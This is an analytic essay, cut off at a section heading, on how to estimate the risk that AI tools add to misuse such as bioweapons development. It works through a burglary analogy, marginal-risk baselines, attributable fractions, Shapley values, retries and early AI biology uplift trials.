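A tool's estimated effect also depends on how the analyst divides the project into stages. If the stages are broad, strong help on one task and no help on another average out to "some help", which describes neither. If they are very narrow, the analyst needs dozens of probabilities that nobody can estimate, and small errors in them build up. A reasonable rule is to split a stage when the tool helps with one part much more than another, or when different people would do the two parts. "Getting into the cottage" can stay one stage if a map application doesn't help with any of it. If the application shows which windows face the road, choosing a way in and forcing it open should be separate stages, because the application helps only with the choice.

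To find a missing stage, the analyst can compare what the actor has at the end of each stage with what they need at the start of the next. For example, a list of the stages of a burglary might go from "obtained the goods" to selling them. At the end of the first stage the burglar is still in the house with the television, so the list is missing the stage of carrying it away.

The start and end of the list need particular care. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's analysis of AI and biological weapons runs from malicious intention to deliberate release, because the Centre thinks vaguer assessments can overstate a threat or fail to recognise it. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, told Transformer that AI's help in planning a release might be a bigger near-term risk than its help in designing a weapon. An analyst whose list ended in the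 laboratory could not assess that claim, because the list would leave out the release.

Past attempts can also show which stages a list has left out, but in biology there are very few. Stephanie Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. An analyst should therefore keep a stage on the list even if no known attempt has failed there.

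An actor can pay someone else to do some stages of the work. Scientists have been able to order custom DNA since the early 2000s, and "cloud laboratories" now let customers direct robots to run experiments, though many tasks are still too complicated to automate fully. An analyst who assumes that the actor must do all the work will overstate the difficulty.

But hiring someone to do the work replaces one requirement with others. A burglar who hires a locksmith no longer needs to know about locks, but he needs money and a convincing story, and the locksmith becomes a witness. The analyst should add these new requirements to the list and ask whether the tool helps with them too. A chatbot that is no use for picking a lock might be very good at writing the convincing story. The baseline should also include the option to hire someone. If the burglar could have hired the same locksmith anyway,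 a tool that teaches him to pick locks may save him a fee without making the burglary more likely to succeed.

An actor can skip a stage, usually by accepting a worse result. For example, a group that doesn't test what it has made saves time, but takes a greater risk that it won't work. A tool can then seem to have removed a stage when the actor has only accepted a worse result. To avoid this mistake, the analyst should either fix the aim in advance or treat the crude and ambitious versions as separate projects.

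### The baseline

Common baselines are no tools, the internet, the tools from some fixed past year, and the products that rivals offer now. Of the ten burglars looking for a cottage, two found it with a paper map and nine with a map application. If one would have found it with no help and eight with a rival's application, then the first application adds eight burglars against no tools, seven against the paper map and one against its rival. All three figures are correct, but people could quote them in an argument as if they contradicted one another.

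Even "the internet" is now ambiguous as a baseline, because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Researchers who want a group without AI have to switch those answers off. They can then measure what AI has added, but their baseline no longer matches what an ordinary person finds online. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines its baseline as the risk without language models, and estimates it from past incidents, historical frequencies and experts' comments before adding AI to the scenario.

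The risk that a technology adds beyond the technologies already available is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that others can download, modify and run them. They asked how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

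1. specify the threat;
2. assess the risk that exists without open models;
3. assess the defences that exist without them;
4. give evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They attributed the bitterness of the debate partly to studies covering different steps and making different assumptions. A study that shows a model writing a convincing scam email provides evidence about the threat, but doesn't measure how many such emails criminals already send or how well spam filters catch them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but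 finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists.

The amount added should be an absolute figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and sharks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise would mean many extra deaths from heart attacks but hardly any from sharks.

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline can move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

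Suppose ten models come out one after another, each raising the risk of some harm by 10% over the level before it, and companies allow any release that adds less than 15% to that level. Every model passes, but the increases compound, so the risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. If companies instead used a fixed baseline, the risk before the first model, then the second model would fail because it would bring the total increase to 21%. If ten different companies had released the models, each could truthfully claim to have added very little.

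*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparisons with existing models could let total risk grow exponentially in this way. It is most concerned about open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model within hours but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that such comparisons can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

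The essay *marginal risk is bs* rejects the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is an imaginary laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. This is a good reason to distrust careless uses of marginal risk, but it doesn't refute the idea itself. If ten such laboratories run independent risks, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is about 9.6%. An eleventh raises it to about 10.5%, so its marginal risk, correctly calculated, is nearly the full 1% even though the others already exist, and that is large enough to condemn it.

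A company can use its rivals' products as the baseline only if they would replace its own. If a criminal can get the same help from another chatbot, removing one chatbot changes little. But chatbots with the same test scores may not be interchangeable, since one may be cheaper, reach more people or refuse fewer dangerous requests. It also matters whether the rival product will stay available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a trap in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

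The moving baseline is useful for estimating what would change if this company kept this model back today. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a generally sensible approach but notes that some companies' policies now let them lower their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A fixed baseline measures how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. An analyst can report both figures, with the date of each baseline. The fixed baseline will become harder to use because researchers will struggle to find participants who have never worked with AI, and because defences, prices and other technologies will also have changed since the chosen year.

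### The outcome

Success is the most obvious outcome to measure, but a tool can also change how long a project takes, what it costs, how much harm it does and how many people can attempt it. Suppose half of a group of trained scientists complete a task whether or not they have a chatbot, but they need ten days with it and twenty without. A study that recorded only success would show no uplift, even though the chatbot had doubled their speed.

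Speed can also affect success at a later stage. If a group has a 3% chance of discovery on each day it works, its chance of remaining undiscovered is 54% over twenty days and 74% over ten. Time would matter less to a state that works in secure facilities and has no deadline. Cost matters too, because more people can afford a cheaper project.

Moulange's comments on states show how much the choice of outcome matters. He argued that the most capable programmes would gain little from AI, yet he is "deeply worried" about AI helping them. These views are consistent because AI would barely raise the chance of making a biological weapon for a state that can already make one, but it might help that state make a much more harmful one. A study that recorded only success or failure could not detect that change.

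### The National Academies framework

In 2016 the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to assess how people might misuse synthetic biology. The resulting report, published in 2018, set out a framework that people with different kinds of expertise could apply, including intelligence analysts and public health specialists. DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, describe its four factors:

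- usability of the technology: how readily an actor could use it;
- usability as a weapon: whether it could help create and deliver one;
- requirements of actors: the expertise and resources they would need;
- potential for mitigation: how well existing policies and programmes could prevent an attack, limit its effects or identify who was responsible.

The framework covers two of the four choices directly. Its requirements describe the actor, and its two kinds of usability separate the stage of making something from the stage of using it. It treats the baseline less explicitly. The committee asked what was possible at the time, and then which bottlenecks would have to disappear before someone could misuse a new technology. By considering mitigation, the framework also includes defenders, whom an analyst can easily forget while studying attackers.

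The committee could not predict when a theoretical capability would become practical, so it ranked capabilities by concern rather than assigning probabilities. It placed the re-creation of known disease-causing viruses near the top. It put altering human populations with gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population by inheritance) at the bottom, because that would take many generations.

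A ranking like this helps a government decide what to examine first, but it doesn't show how far apart the items are. The top capability might be slightly more worrying than the next or a hundred times more, and a government deciding how much to spend on each would want to know which. The framework also leaves out benefits, and DiEuliis and colleagues find that few frameworks of this kind weigh risks and benefits together.

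Its separate factors do make it easy to update. In 2018 the committee thought that poor understanding of the microbiome, the community of microbes in and on the body, was the main obstacle to misusing it. Research then advanced quickly, and American regulators approved two treatments based on it. DiEuliis and colleagues accept that this could make the technology more usable. But the treatments' effects last about two weeks at most and require high, regular doses, so its usability as a weapon may have changed very little. Someone who gave the technology a single score could have missed the difference.

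DiEuliis and colleagues also considered generative AI, mainly by reviewing the concerns in other reports. They thought the 2018 framework was probably sufficient for assessing new technologies that affect conventional biological weapons, but less suitable for assessing economic harm or wider threats to national security.

The National Academies later studied AI specifically, as a 2023 presidential order had requested. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, the new study assessed three capabilities separately. It found that existing or near-term tools could design biological molecules, including toxins, but could not design new viruses or modify known viruses and bacteria to make them more harmful. It also found that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into something physical.

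Part of this verdict soon needed qualification. In September 2025 scientists reported that they had used an AI model to design complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and that many of the viruses they made from these designs worked. The viruses don't infect people, and specialists had to adapt the model and do the laboratory work. The result changes the answer only for specialists at the design stage, and leaves open how much a novice could do with the same model.

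### Rewriting a vague claim

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in 2025, warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the sentence at its opening. The sentence is almost certainly true, because "could" allows for any probability above zero. But "malicious actors" might be teenagers or governments, and "synthesize" might mean designing a pathogen on a screen or making one in a laboratory. Readers also can't tell which existing pathways the new ones are being compared with, or whether the new ones would be more reliable, faster or cheaper.

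An analyst could turn the claim into this question: how much does access to a named AI model with its normal safeguards increase the share of people who complete a harmless laboratory task within eight weeks? The participants would have a doctorate in biology but no experience of this kind of work, and each would work alone. The task would be chosen to resemble the stage of making something work. The comparison group would be similar people who have the internet and the AI tools of December 2023.

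The question covers much less than the original sentence, so a government would need to ask it again about novices and organised groups, and about the other stages. But researchers could answer it with a number, such as an increase from 20% to 30%, and someone who disagreed would have to object to a particular choice or measurement.

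## Calculating what help at one stage does to the whole project

Once an analyst has chosen the actor, the stages and the baseline, fairly simple arithmetic shows how much help at one stage changes the whole. Suppose that a burglar must pass four stages. He has a 0.5 chance of finding a particular cottage, a 0.1 chance of getting in, a 0.4 chance of carrying the goods away unseen and a 0.5 chance of selling them. The numbers are imaginary, and each is his chance at that stage once he has reached it. His chance of completing the burglary is their product:

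0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01

He therefore succeeds about once in 100 attempts.

### Help at the bottleneck and elsewhere

Suppose a lock-picking guide raises the burglar's chance of getting in by ten percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.2. His chance of completing the burglary doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. A map application that raises his chance of finding the cottage by the same ten points, from 0.5 to 0.6, multiplies his chance of completing the burglary by only 1.2, to 0.012. The chance of completing the burglary grows by the same factor as the chance of completing the stage, so ten points help much more at a stage that starts at 0.1 than at one that starts at 0.5.

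Help at one stage can also raise the overall chance of success only so far. Perfect directions to the cottage can at most double it, because the burglar already finds the cottage half the time. A guide that opened every door would remove the bottleneck and multiply the chance of success by ten, but only to 0.1, so nine burglaries in ten would still fail.

In general, if P is the chance of completing the project and p is the chance of passing one stage, solving that stage completely adds P × (1/p − 1). For the door this is 0.01 × 9, or 0.09. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (Demidont, 2026) derives the same formula for people trying to overturn an algorithm's wrong decision about their credit, job or health care. In the paper's model, they have a 0.0018% chance of getting past all 11 barriers. Removing the most restrictive barrier, a lack of legal knowledge,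 adds only 0.0054 percentage points.

Demidont concludes that reforms aimed at a single barrier achieve very little when the overall chance of success is this low. That is reasonable for appeals, but the same reform makes success four times as likely. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, a fourfold increase in a tiny chance of success might matter a great deal.

The value of help at one stage also depends on how hard the others are. Suppose new tools completely solve the burglar's stages in this order: opening the door, carrying the goods, finding the cottage and selling. His chance of success rises from 0.01 to 0.1, then to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Solving selling last adds 0.5, but solving it first would have added only 0.01.

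Modest help at every stage can also have a large combined effect. A tool that multiplied each of the four chances by 1.2 would multiply the total by about 2.07, slightly more than the guide did by doubling his chance at the door. A general-purpose chatbot might help in this way, and a study of any one stage would find only a small improvement.

### Four measures of the same improvement

Let p₀ be the chance of success without the tool and p₁ the chance with it. The table shows four common measures of the lock-picking guide's effect, at the door and over the whole burglary.

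| Measure | Formula | Getting in (0.1 to 0.2) | Whole burglary (0.01 to 0.02) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 100 × (p₁ − p₀) | 10 | 1 | How many more of every 100 attempts succeed? |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 2 | 2 | How many times as likely is success? |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.25 | 2.02 | By what factor do the odds of success change? |
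| Attributable fraction | 1 − p₀ / p₁ | 50% | 50% | What share of successes with the tool would not have happened without it? |

The percentage-point gain is the right measure for estimating extra harm, because an analyst can multiply it by the number of attempts and the damage each success does. The literature is inconsistent about what to call it. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* uses "attributable risk" for this difference between two rates, while *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) describes that name as a mistake and recommends "risk difference".

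The risk ratio is convenient because it carries over from one stage to the whole project. If the guide doubles the chance of getting in and changes nothing else, it doubles the chance of completing the burglary, whatever the chances at the other three stages. The percentage-point gain doesn't carry over this way, and in the table it shrinks from ten points to one.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so a chance of 0.2 means odds of one to four. The odds ratio is useful for comparing people who start at different levels. In the earlier example of an S-shaped curve, the novice, the trained scientist and the expert team had very different percentage-point gains, but the tool multiplied the odds of all three by about 2.7. Statistical models that combine data from such people therefore often report an odds ratio.

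Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. The two are close when success is rare, as it is for the whole burglary, but the gap grows as success becomes more common. If a tool raises the chance of success at some stage from 0.5 to 0.9, the odds ratio is 9, but success is only 1.8 times as likely. If the chance without the tool is p₀, the risk ratio equals the odds ratio divided by (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio).

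The attributable fraction estimates what share of past successes depended on the help. Suppose 1,000 burglars reach the door, and that 100 would get in without the guide and 200 with it. If the guide never hinders anyone, the 200 include all of the original 100, so half of the successes depended on the guide. But if it confuses 40 burglars who would have got in without it, only 60 of the original 100 succeed. The other 140 successes depended on the guide, so the true share is 70%, even though the totals are the same.

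Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, call this true share the probability of necessity. It equals the attributable fraction if the tool never turns a success into a failure, and can be higher otherwise. A trial that found 10% success without the guide and 20% with it would show only that the share is between 50% and 100%, because we can't observe how the same burglar's attempt would go both with and without the guide. In one of their examples, a treatment makes an outcome more likely in half of a population and less likely in the other half. The outcome's overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, yet at least 60% of the cases that occur with the treatment would not have occurred without it.

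This has mattered in court because a risk ratio of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%, the point at which a cause becomes "more likely than not". Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 American case about silicone breast implants in which the court required evidence of a doubled risk before the implants could count as the cause of a particular woman's cancer. If implants had prevented some cancers while causing others, a risk ratio below 2 could have been compatible with the same 50% probability.

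*Probabilities of Causation* adds that users of the tool must not already differ from non-users in their chance of success. Randomly assigning the tool in a trial satisfies this condition, but records of real crimes do not. If skilled burglars buy the guide first, its buyers will have a higher success rate even if the guide is useless, and the formula will count the effect of their skill as an effect of the guide.

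### Time saved

A tool can save time without changing anyone's chance of success. For stages done one after another, Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a stage takes a fraction f of the total time and a tool makes it k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

Suppose a burglary takes ten hours, two of which the burglar spends finding the cottage. A map application that makes this stage ten times faster cuts the two hours to 12 minutes. The whole job then takes 8.2 hours, so it is about 1.22 times as fast. Even an application that found the cottage instantly would leave eight hours of work, making the job 1.25 times as fast. If carrying the goods took five of the ten hours, a van that halved that time would help more, making the job about 1.33 times as fast.

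The stage that takes longest may not be the one at which most attempts fail, so the bottleneck for time may differ from the bottleneck for success. The formula also assumes that no two stages overlap. If an accomplice looked for a buyer during the burglary, finding the buyer faster might save no time. And a group that works faster may use the hours it saves to attempt something bigger instead of stopping sooner.

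Attributable fractions can miss help that only makes an outcome happen sooner. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes cases in which a factor played a part from cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without it. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a substance at work that brings on asthma in people who would have developed it later anyway. The usual formulas do not count those people. Likewise, if a burglar uses the application but would have found the cottage an hour later with a paper map, his success adds nothing to the attributable fraction.

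### Why "the tool contributed X per cent" can be ill-defined

People often want to know what percentage of a success was due to a particular tool. When two tools work together, this question may have several answers. Suppose the burglar can get a lock-picking guide and a set of lock picks. Either one alone raises his chance of opening the door from 0.1 to 0.2, but both together raise it to 1. His chance of completing the burglary is then 0.01 with neither, 0.02 with either alone and 0.10 with both.

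If he has both the guide and the picks, taking away the guide lowers his chance from 0.10 to 0.02, a loss of 0.08. Taking away the picks instead also lowers it by 0.08. If each tool gets credit for the loss from removing it, the credits add up to 0.16, though the tools together added only 0.09. The total is too high because both credits include the extra benefit of having the two tools together.

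*The causal pie model* illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a source of power. If any one of these were missing, there would be no light, so each is responsible for 100% of the light, and the five together for 500%.

Totals above 100% also occur in real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that attributed 39.1% of oesophageal cancer deaths in 2017 to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, a total of 115.8%. When a death has several joint causes, preventing any one of them can prevent the death, so these shares can overlap. For the same reason, the remainder after subtracting one share from 100% has no simple meaning. *What Does the Population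 Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people took a figure of about 25% for the main risk factors for breast cancer to mean that the other 75% was unexplained.

When tools can replace each other, the credits add up to too little. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Either would have done it without the other, so removing one changes nothing and each gets no credit. The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage. Removing any one person would not prevent the damage, so the removal method assigns responsibility to none of them.

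### Dividing the credit

Shapley values divide a total among contributors so that the shares add up to that total. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the calculation as letting the contributors join in a random order. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

The burglar can get the guide and the picks in only two orders. In either order, the first tool adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.08. Each tool therefore adds an average of (0.01 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.045, and the two averages sum to the total gain of 0.09.

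Shapley's example of gloves shows how the method treats substitutes. A pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a right glove and two people each have a left one, the method gives the owner of the right glove about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. If each glove were instead valued by how much the total would fall without it, the right glove would be worth the whole dollar and each left glove nothing.

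Epidemiologists use the same method for diseases. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) calculate how much disease would disappear as they remove one risk factor after another. In the burglar's case, removing the guide first eliminates 80% of the successes, and removing the picks next eliminates another 10%. If the picks are removed first, they account for the 80% and the guide for the 10%, so each tool averages 45%. The remaining 10% of successes would happen without either tool. Ferguson and colleagues study ten risk factors for stroke, which can be removed in more than 3.6 million different orders, so they sample orders at random.

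They also point out that removing one factor can change another. A better diet, for example, may lower blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards would achieve less. Someone who takes a tool from the burglar should also ask what he would do next. If losing the guide made him practise on his own lock, his chance might fall by less than 0.08.

A policymaker deciding whether to restrict the guide needs the removal figure. If the picks will remain available, restricting the guide lowers the burglar's chance by 0.08. Suppose the restriction is justified only if it lowers the chance by at least 0.05. A policymaker who relied on the Shapley share of 0.045 would wrongly leave the guide alone. The removal figure also depends on what else the policymaker does. If the picks are going to disappear anyway, restricting the guide lowers the chance only from 0.02 to 0.01.

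The essay *Shapley values* disagrees, and recommends that people use the shares to choose what to do. In one example, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If both fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project would fail without either donor's money. Each donor therefore prefers it to a separate project, and together they achieve 15 units instead of 20. The essay is right that adding up such claims misleads people. But the donors could avoid the mistake by comparing the two combined plans, and two regulators who can each restrict one tool could do the same.

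The Shapley split is useful after the choice, when someone has to divide a cost. A government that wanted the sellers of the guide and the picks to pay for burglary prevention could charge them equally, because their Shapley shares are equal. If it used the removal figures instead, it would charge them for more harm than the tools had caused.

Even then, the shares depend on how one counts the contributors. In the essay's example, an organisation sends out reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use a state's vaccination service. If the state counts as one contributor, the organisation's share is 250,000 people. If the state counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the organisation's share falls to about 45,000, though it has done the same work. The guide's share changes in the same way. If the set of picks consists of two parts that are useless on their own, and the calculation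 counts each part as a tool, the guide's share drops from 0.045 to about 0.033, although removing the guide still causes a loss of 0.08.

### Retries

Now suppose the burglar can try the door on ten nights instead of one, with a 0.1 chance of getting in each night. His chance of failing every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so his chance of getting in at least once is about 0.65. A guide that doubles his nightly chance to 0.2 raises this to about 0.89. The risk ratio is 2 for one night but only about 1.37 for all ten, because he would probably have got in eventually without the guide.

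In absolute terms, however, the guide now adds more. With retries, it raises the chance of completing the whole burglary from about 6.5% to 8.9%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points instead of one. The door is also no longer the stage at which he is most likely to fail, since his chance of getting past it is 0.65, compared with 0.4 for carrying the goods away. A study that measured only a single try would have wrongly identified the door as the bottleneck.

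Speed can have almost the same effect as skill here. If a tool let the burglar make 20 tries in the same ten nights, each still with a 0.1 chance of success, he would get in about 88% of the time.

Retries help less if a failure can end the project. If each failed try carries a 10% chance of arrest, the burglar's chance of getting in within ten tries falls to about 46% without the guide and 69% with it. Retries also help less if the same people keep failing. If half of all burglars have a 20% chance each night and the other half can never open this kind of lock, the average chance on the first night is still 10%, but only about 45% of burglars will have got in after ten nights, rather than 65%.

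Demidont tested how much retries change the conclusion about appeals. With one attempt at each barrier, about 88% of the possible improvement depended on reforming three groups of barriers together. That share fell to 53% with two attempts at each barrier and 25% with three.

### Skills that go together

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the same people tend to do well at several stages. Suppose the burglar's 0.5 chance of finding the cottage and 0.5 chance of selling the goods are averages over two equally large groups. Beginners have a 0.2 chance at each stage, and experienced burglars have a 0.8 chance. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.25 chance of passing both stages. But the chance of passing both is 0.04 for beginners and 0.64 for experienced burglars, which averages 0.34. The chance of completing the burglary is then 0.0136, over a third higher than the original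 0.01.

Multiplication still works if each stage's success rate is measured among people who completed the earlier stages. Of the burglars who find the cottage, 80% are experienced, so their average chance of selling the goods is 0.68. Multiplying this by the 0.5 chance of finding the cottage again gives 0.34. It is a mistake to measure each stage in a fresh group of average people and multiply the results, but a tempting one because such studies are easier to run.

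Suppose a map application raises beginners' chance of finding the cottage from 0.2 to 0.8 and does nothing for experienced burglars. The average chance at that stage rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a risk ratio of 1.6. But the chance of completing the burglary rises only from 0.0136 to 0.016, a risk ratio of about 1.18, because the additional people who find the cottage are all beginners, who will usually fail to sell what they take.

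Accounting for skill shared across many stages can greatly change the estimated chance of completing them all. When Demidont assumed that success at the 11 barriers was moderately correlated, without changing the average chance of passing each one, the chance of passing them all rose from 0.0018% to 3.2%. Reforming one group of barriers still achieved far less than reforming all of them, so the comparison between policies was much more reliable than the estimated chance of passing every barrier.

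### Alternative routes

If a burglar can try several independent routes past the same obstacle, his chance of passing it is one minus the chance that they all fail. Suppose he has a 0.1 chance at the door and, if that fails, a 0.3 chance at a window. His chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The lock-picking guide doubles his chance at the door to 0.2, which raises his chance of getting in to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. His chance of completing the burglary is then only 1.19 times as high as before, because he might have got in through the window anyway.

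A tool can also help by adding a route. If the burglar had never considered windows, and a chatbot suggested one that gave him a 0.1 chance, his overall chance of getting in would rise from 0.1 to 0.19. An experiment that tested people only on the lock would show no benefit from the chatbot.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats separately the case where an actor must choose one route and give up the others. If noise at the door or the window would wake the neighbours and end the burglary, the burglar should choose the window, where his chance of success is 0.3. A guide that raised his chance at the door from 0.1 to 0.2 would not improve his overall chance, but one that raised it above 0.3 would lead him to choose the door.

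The analyst should combine the routes at the stage where they diverge, rather than treat them as separate burglaries. The burglary has a 0.01 probability of success through the door alone and 0.03 through the window alone. The correct combined figure is 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.037. Treating the two probabilities as independent gives 0.0397, which is too high because a burglar who never finds the cottage fails by both routes. The methodology makes no allowance for routes that nobody has thought of, which its developers acknowledge is a simplification.

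### Changes in how many people try

A tool can increase harm by leading more people to attempt an attack, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. It also counts "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. The expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success, so an increase in any of the three raises the total.

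Suppose that 100 burglars try each year, each with a 0.01 chance of success, so that one succeeds in an average year. The guide doubles their chance, which gives two successes. But it also attracts 200 beginners who would not otherwise have tried, and who have a chance of only 0.005 even with the guide. They add one more success, for a total of three among 300 burglars. The success rate is still 0.01, so anyone who followed only that rate would conclude that the guide had made no difference, although the number of successful burglaries had tripled.

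For a very destructive project, the chance of at least one success may matter more than the average number of successes. In this example, that chance rises from about 63% to 95% a year.

The number of people who try may depend on their chance of success, because an easier project is more attractive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts to consider whether AI would attract more attackers, but its calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to the overall chance of success. A trial cannot measure how many people would try, because the researchers decide how many take part.

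### From uncertain stages to a range

In practice, estimates such as the burglar's 0.1 chance of getting through the door are uncertain. Suppose the plausible ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 for finding the cottage, 0.05 to 0.2 for getting in, 0.3 to 0.5 for carrying the goods away and 0.4 to 0.6 for selling them. Multiplying the four lowest values gives 0.0024, and multiplying the four highest gives 0.036. The highest estimate for the whole burglary is 15 times the lowest, though no single stage was uncertain by more than a factor of four.

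If the errors are independent, all four values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, because an overestimate at one stage will often offset an underestimate at another. Analysts usually calculate the combined range with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each stage from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each range above has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor, the product has a 90% range of roughly 0.004 to 0.02.

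But the errors may not be independent. An expert who underestimates burglars will probably do so at every stage, and the total can then be close to one of the extremes. To preserve such patterns, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes all the values in each round of its simulation from the same expert.

Small errors can become large ones in a long chain. In Demidont's model of 11 barriers, randomly varying the inputs by about 25% gave results with a standard deviation of about 110% of their average. An estimate such as "0.0018%" appears far more precise than the inputs could support.

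A range also shows where better evidence would help. In the burglar's case, most of the uncertainty comes from his chance of getting past the door. If a study found that chance to be exactly 0.1, the range for the total would narrow to roughly 0.006 to 0.014. Learning his exact chance of selling the goods would hardly narrow it, so an analyst who can fund only one study should measure his chance at the door.

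Uncertainty about the stages a tool doesn't affect cancels out of the risk ratio. If the guide affects only the door, the risk ratio for the whole burglary is the same however likely the burglar is to find the cottage or sell the goods. Researchers could be fairly sure that a tool doubles the chance of success without knowing whether that chance rises from 0.4% to 0.8% or from 2% to 4%. The second increase adds five times as many successes per attempt, so the analyst should give one range for the ratio and another for the percentage-point gain.

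Even a careful range can miss rare, extreme outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that its ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate the total risk when a few events cause most of the damage. It recommends modelling those events separately. The method can also express a result as the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum. This is often more useful to a decision-maker than an average, because a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $100 million have the same average but call for different preparations.

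## Measuring help with biological tasks in controlled trials

An uplift trial is an experiment in which some people attempt a task with a tool and similar people attempt it without. It can supply the two numbers used in the previous section's calculations, the chances of success with and without the tool. Researchers have published such trials on AI and biology since early 2024. Depending on the trial, participants write plans that nobody will carry out, answer test questions, or do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of a dangerous project.

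### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners complete a laboratory task. They randomly assign people to work with or without the chatbot, because more capable beginners might otherwise choose it more often. In a large enough trial, random assignment makes the two groups similar in skill, patience and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure.

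The control group, which works without the tool, provides the baseline. Anthropic has run several trials of its own models, and it gives the control groups internet access because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

The people who score the work should not know which group it came from, since a scorer who expects AI to help may give the AI group higher marks. Researchers call this blind scoring. They can't blind the participants, who can see whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard.

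Researchers should pre-register the trial by publicly recording the main outcome and planned analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. If a tool has no effect and researchers make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

### The first studies

The first controlled studies tested planning. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily explain it.

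OpenAI published a similar study that month with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The two studies' results are hard to compare because OpenAI's participants had a research version of the model that refused fewer requests, while some of RAND's struggled with refusals. The models in both studies are long out of date.

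### Written and computer tasks

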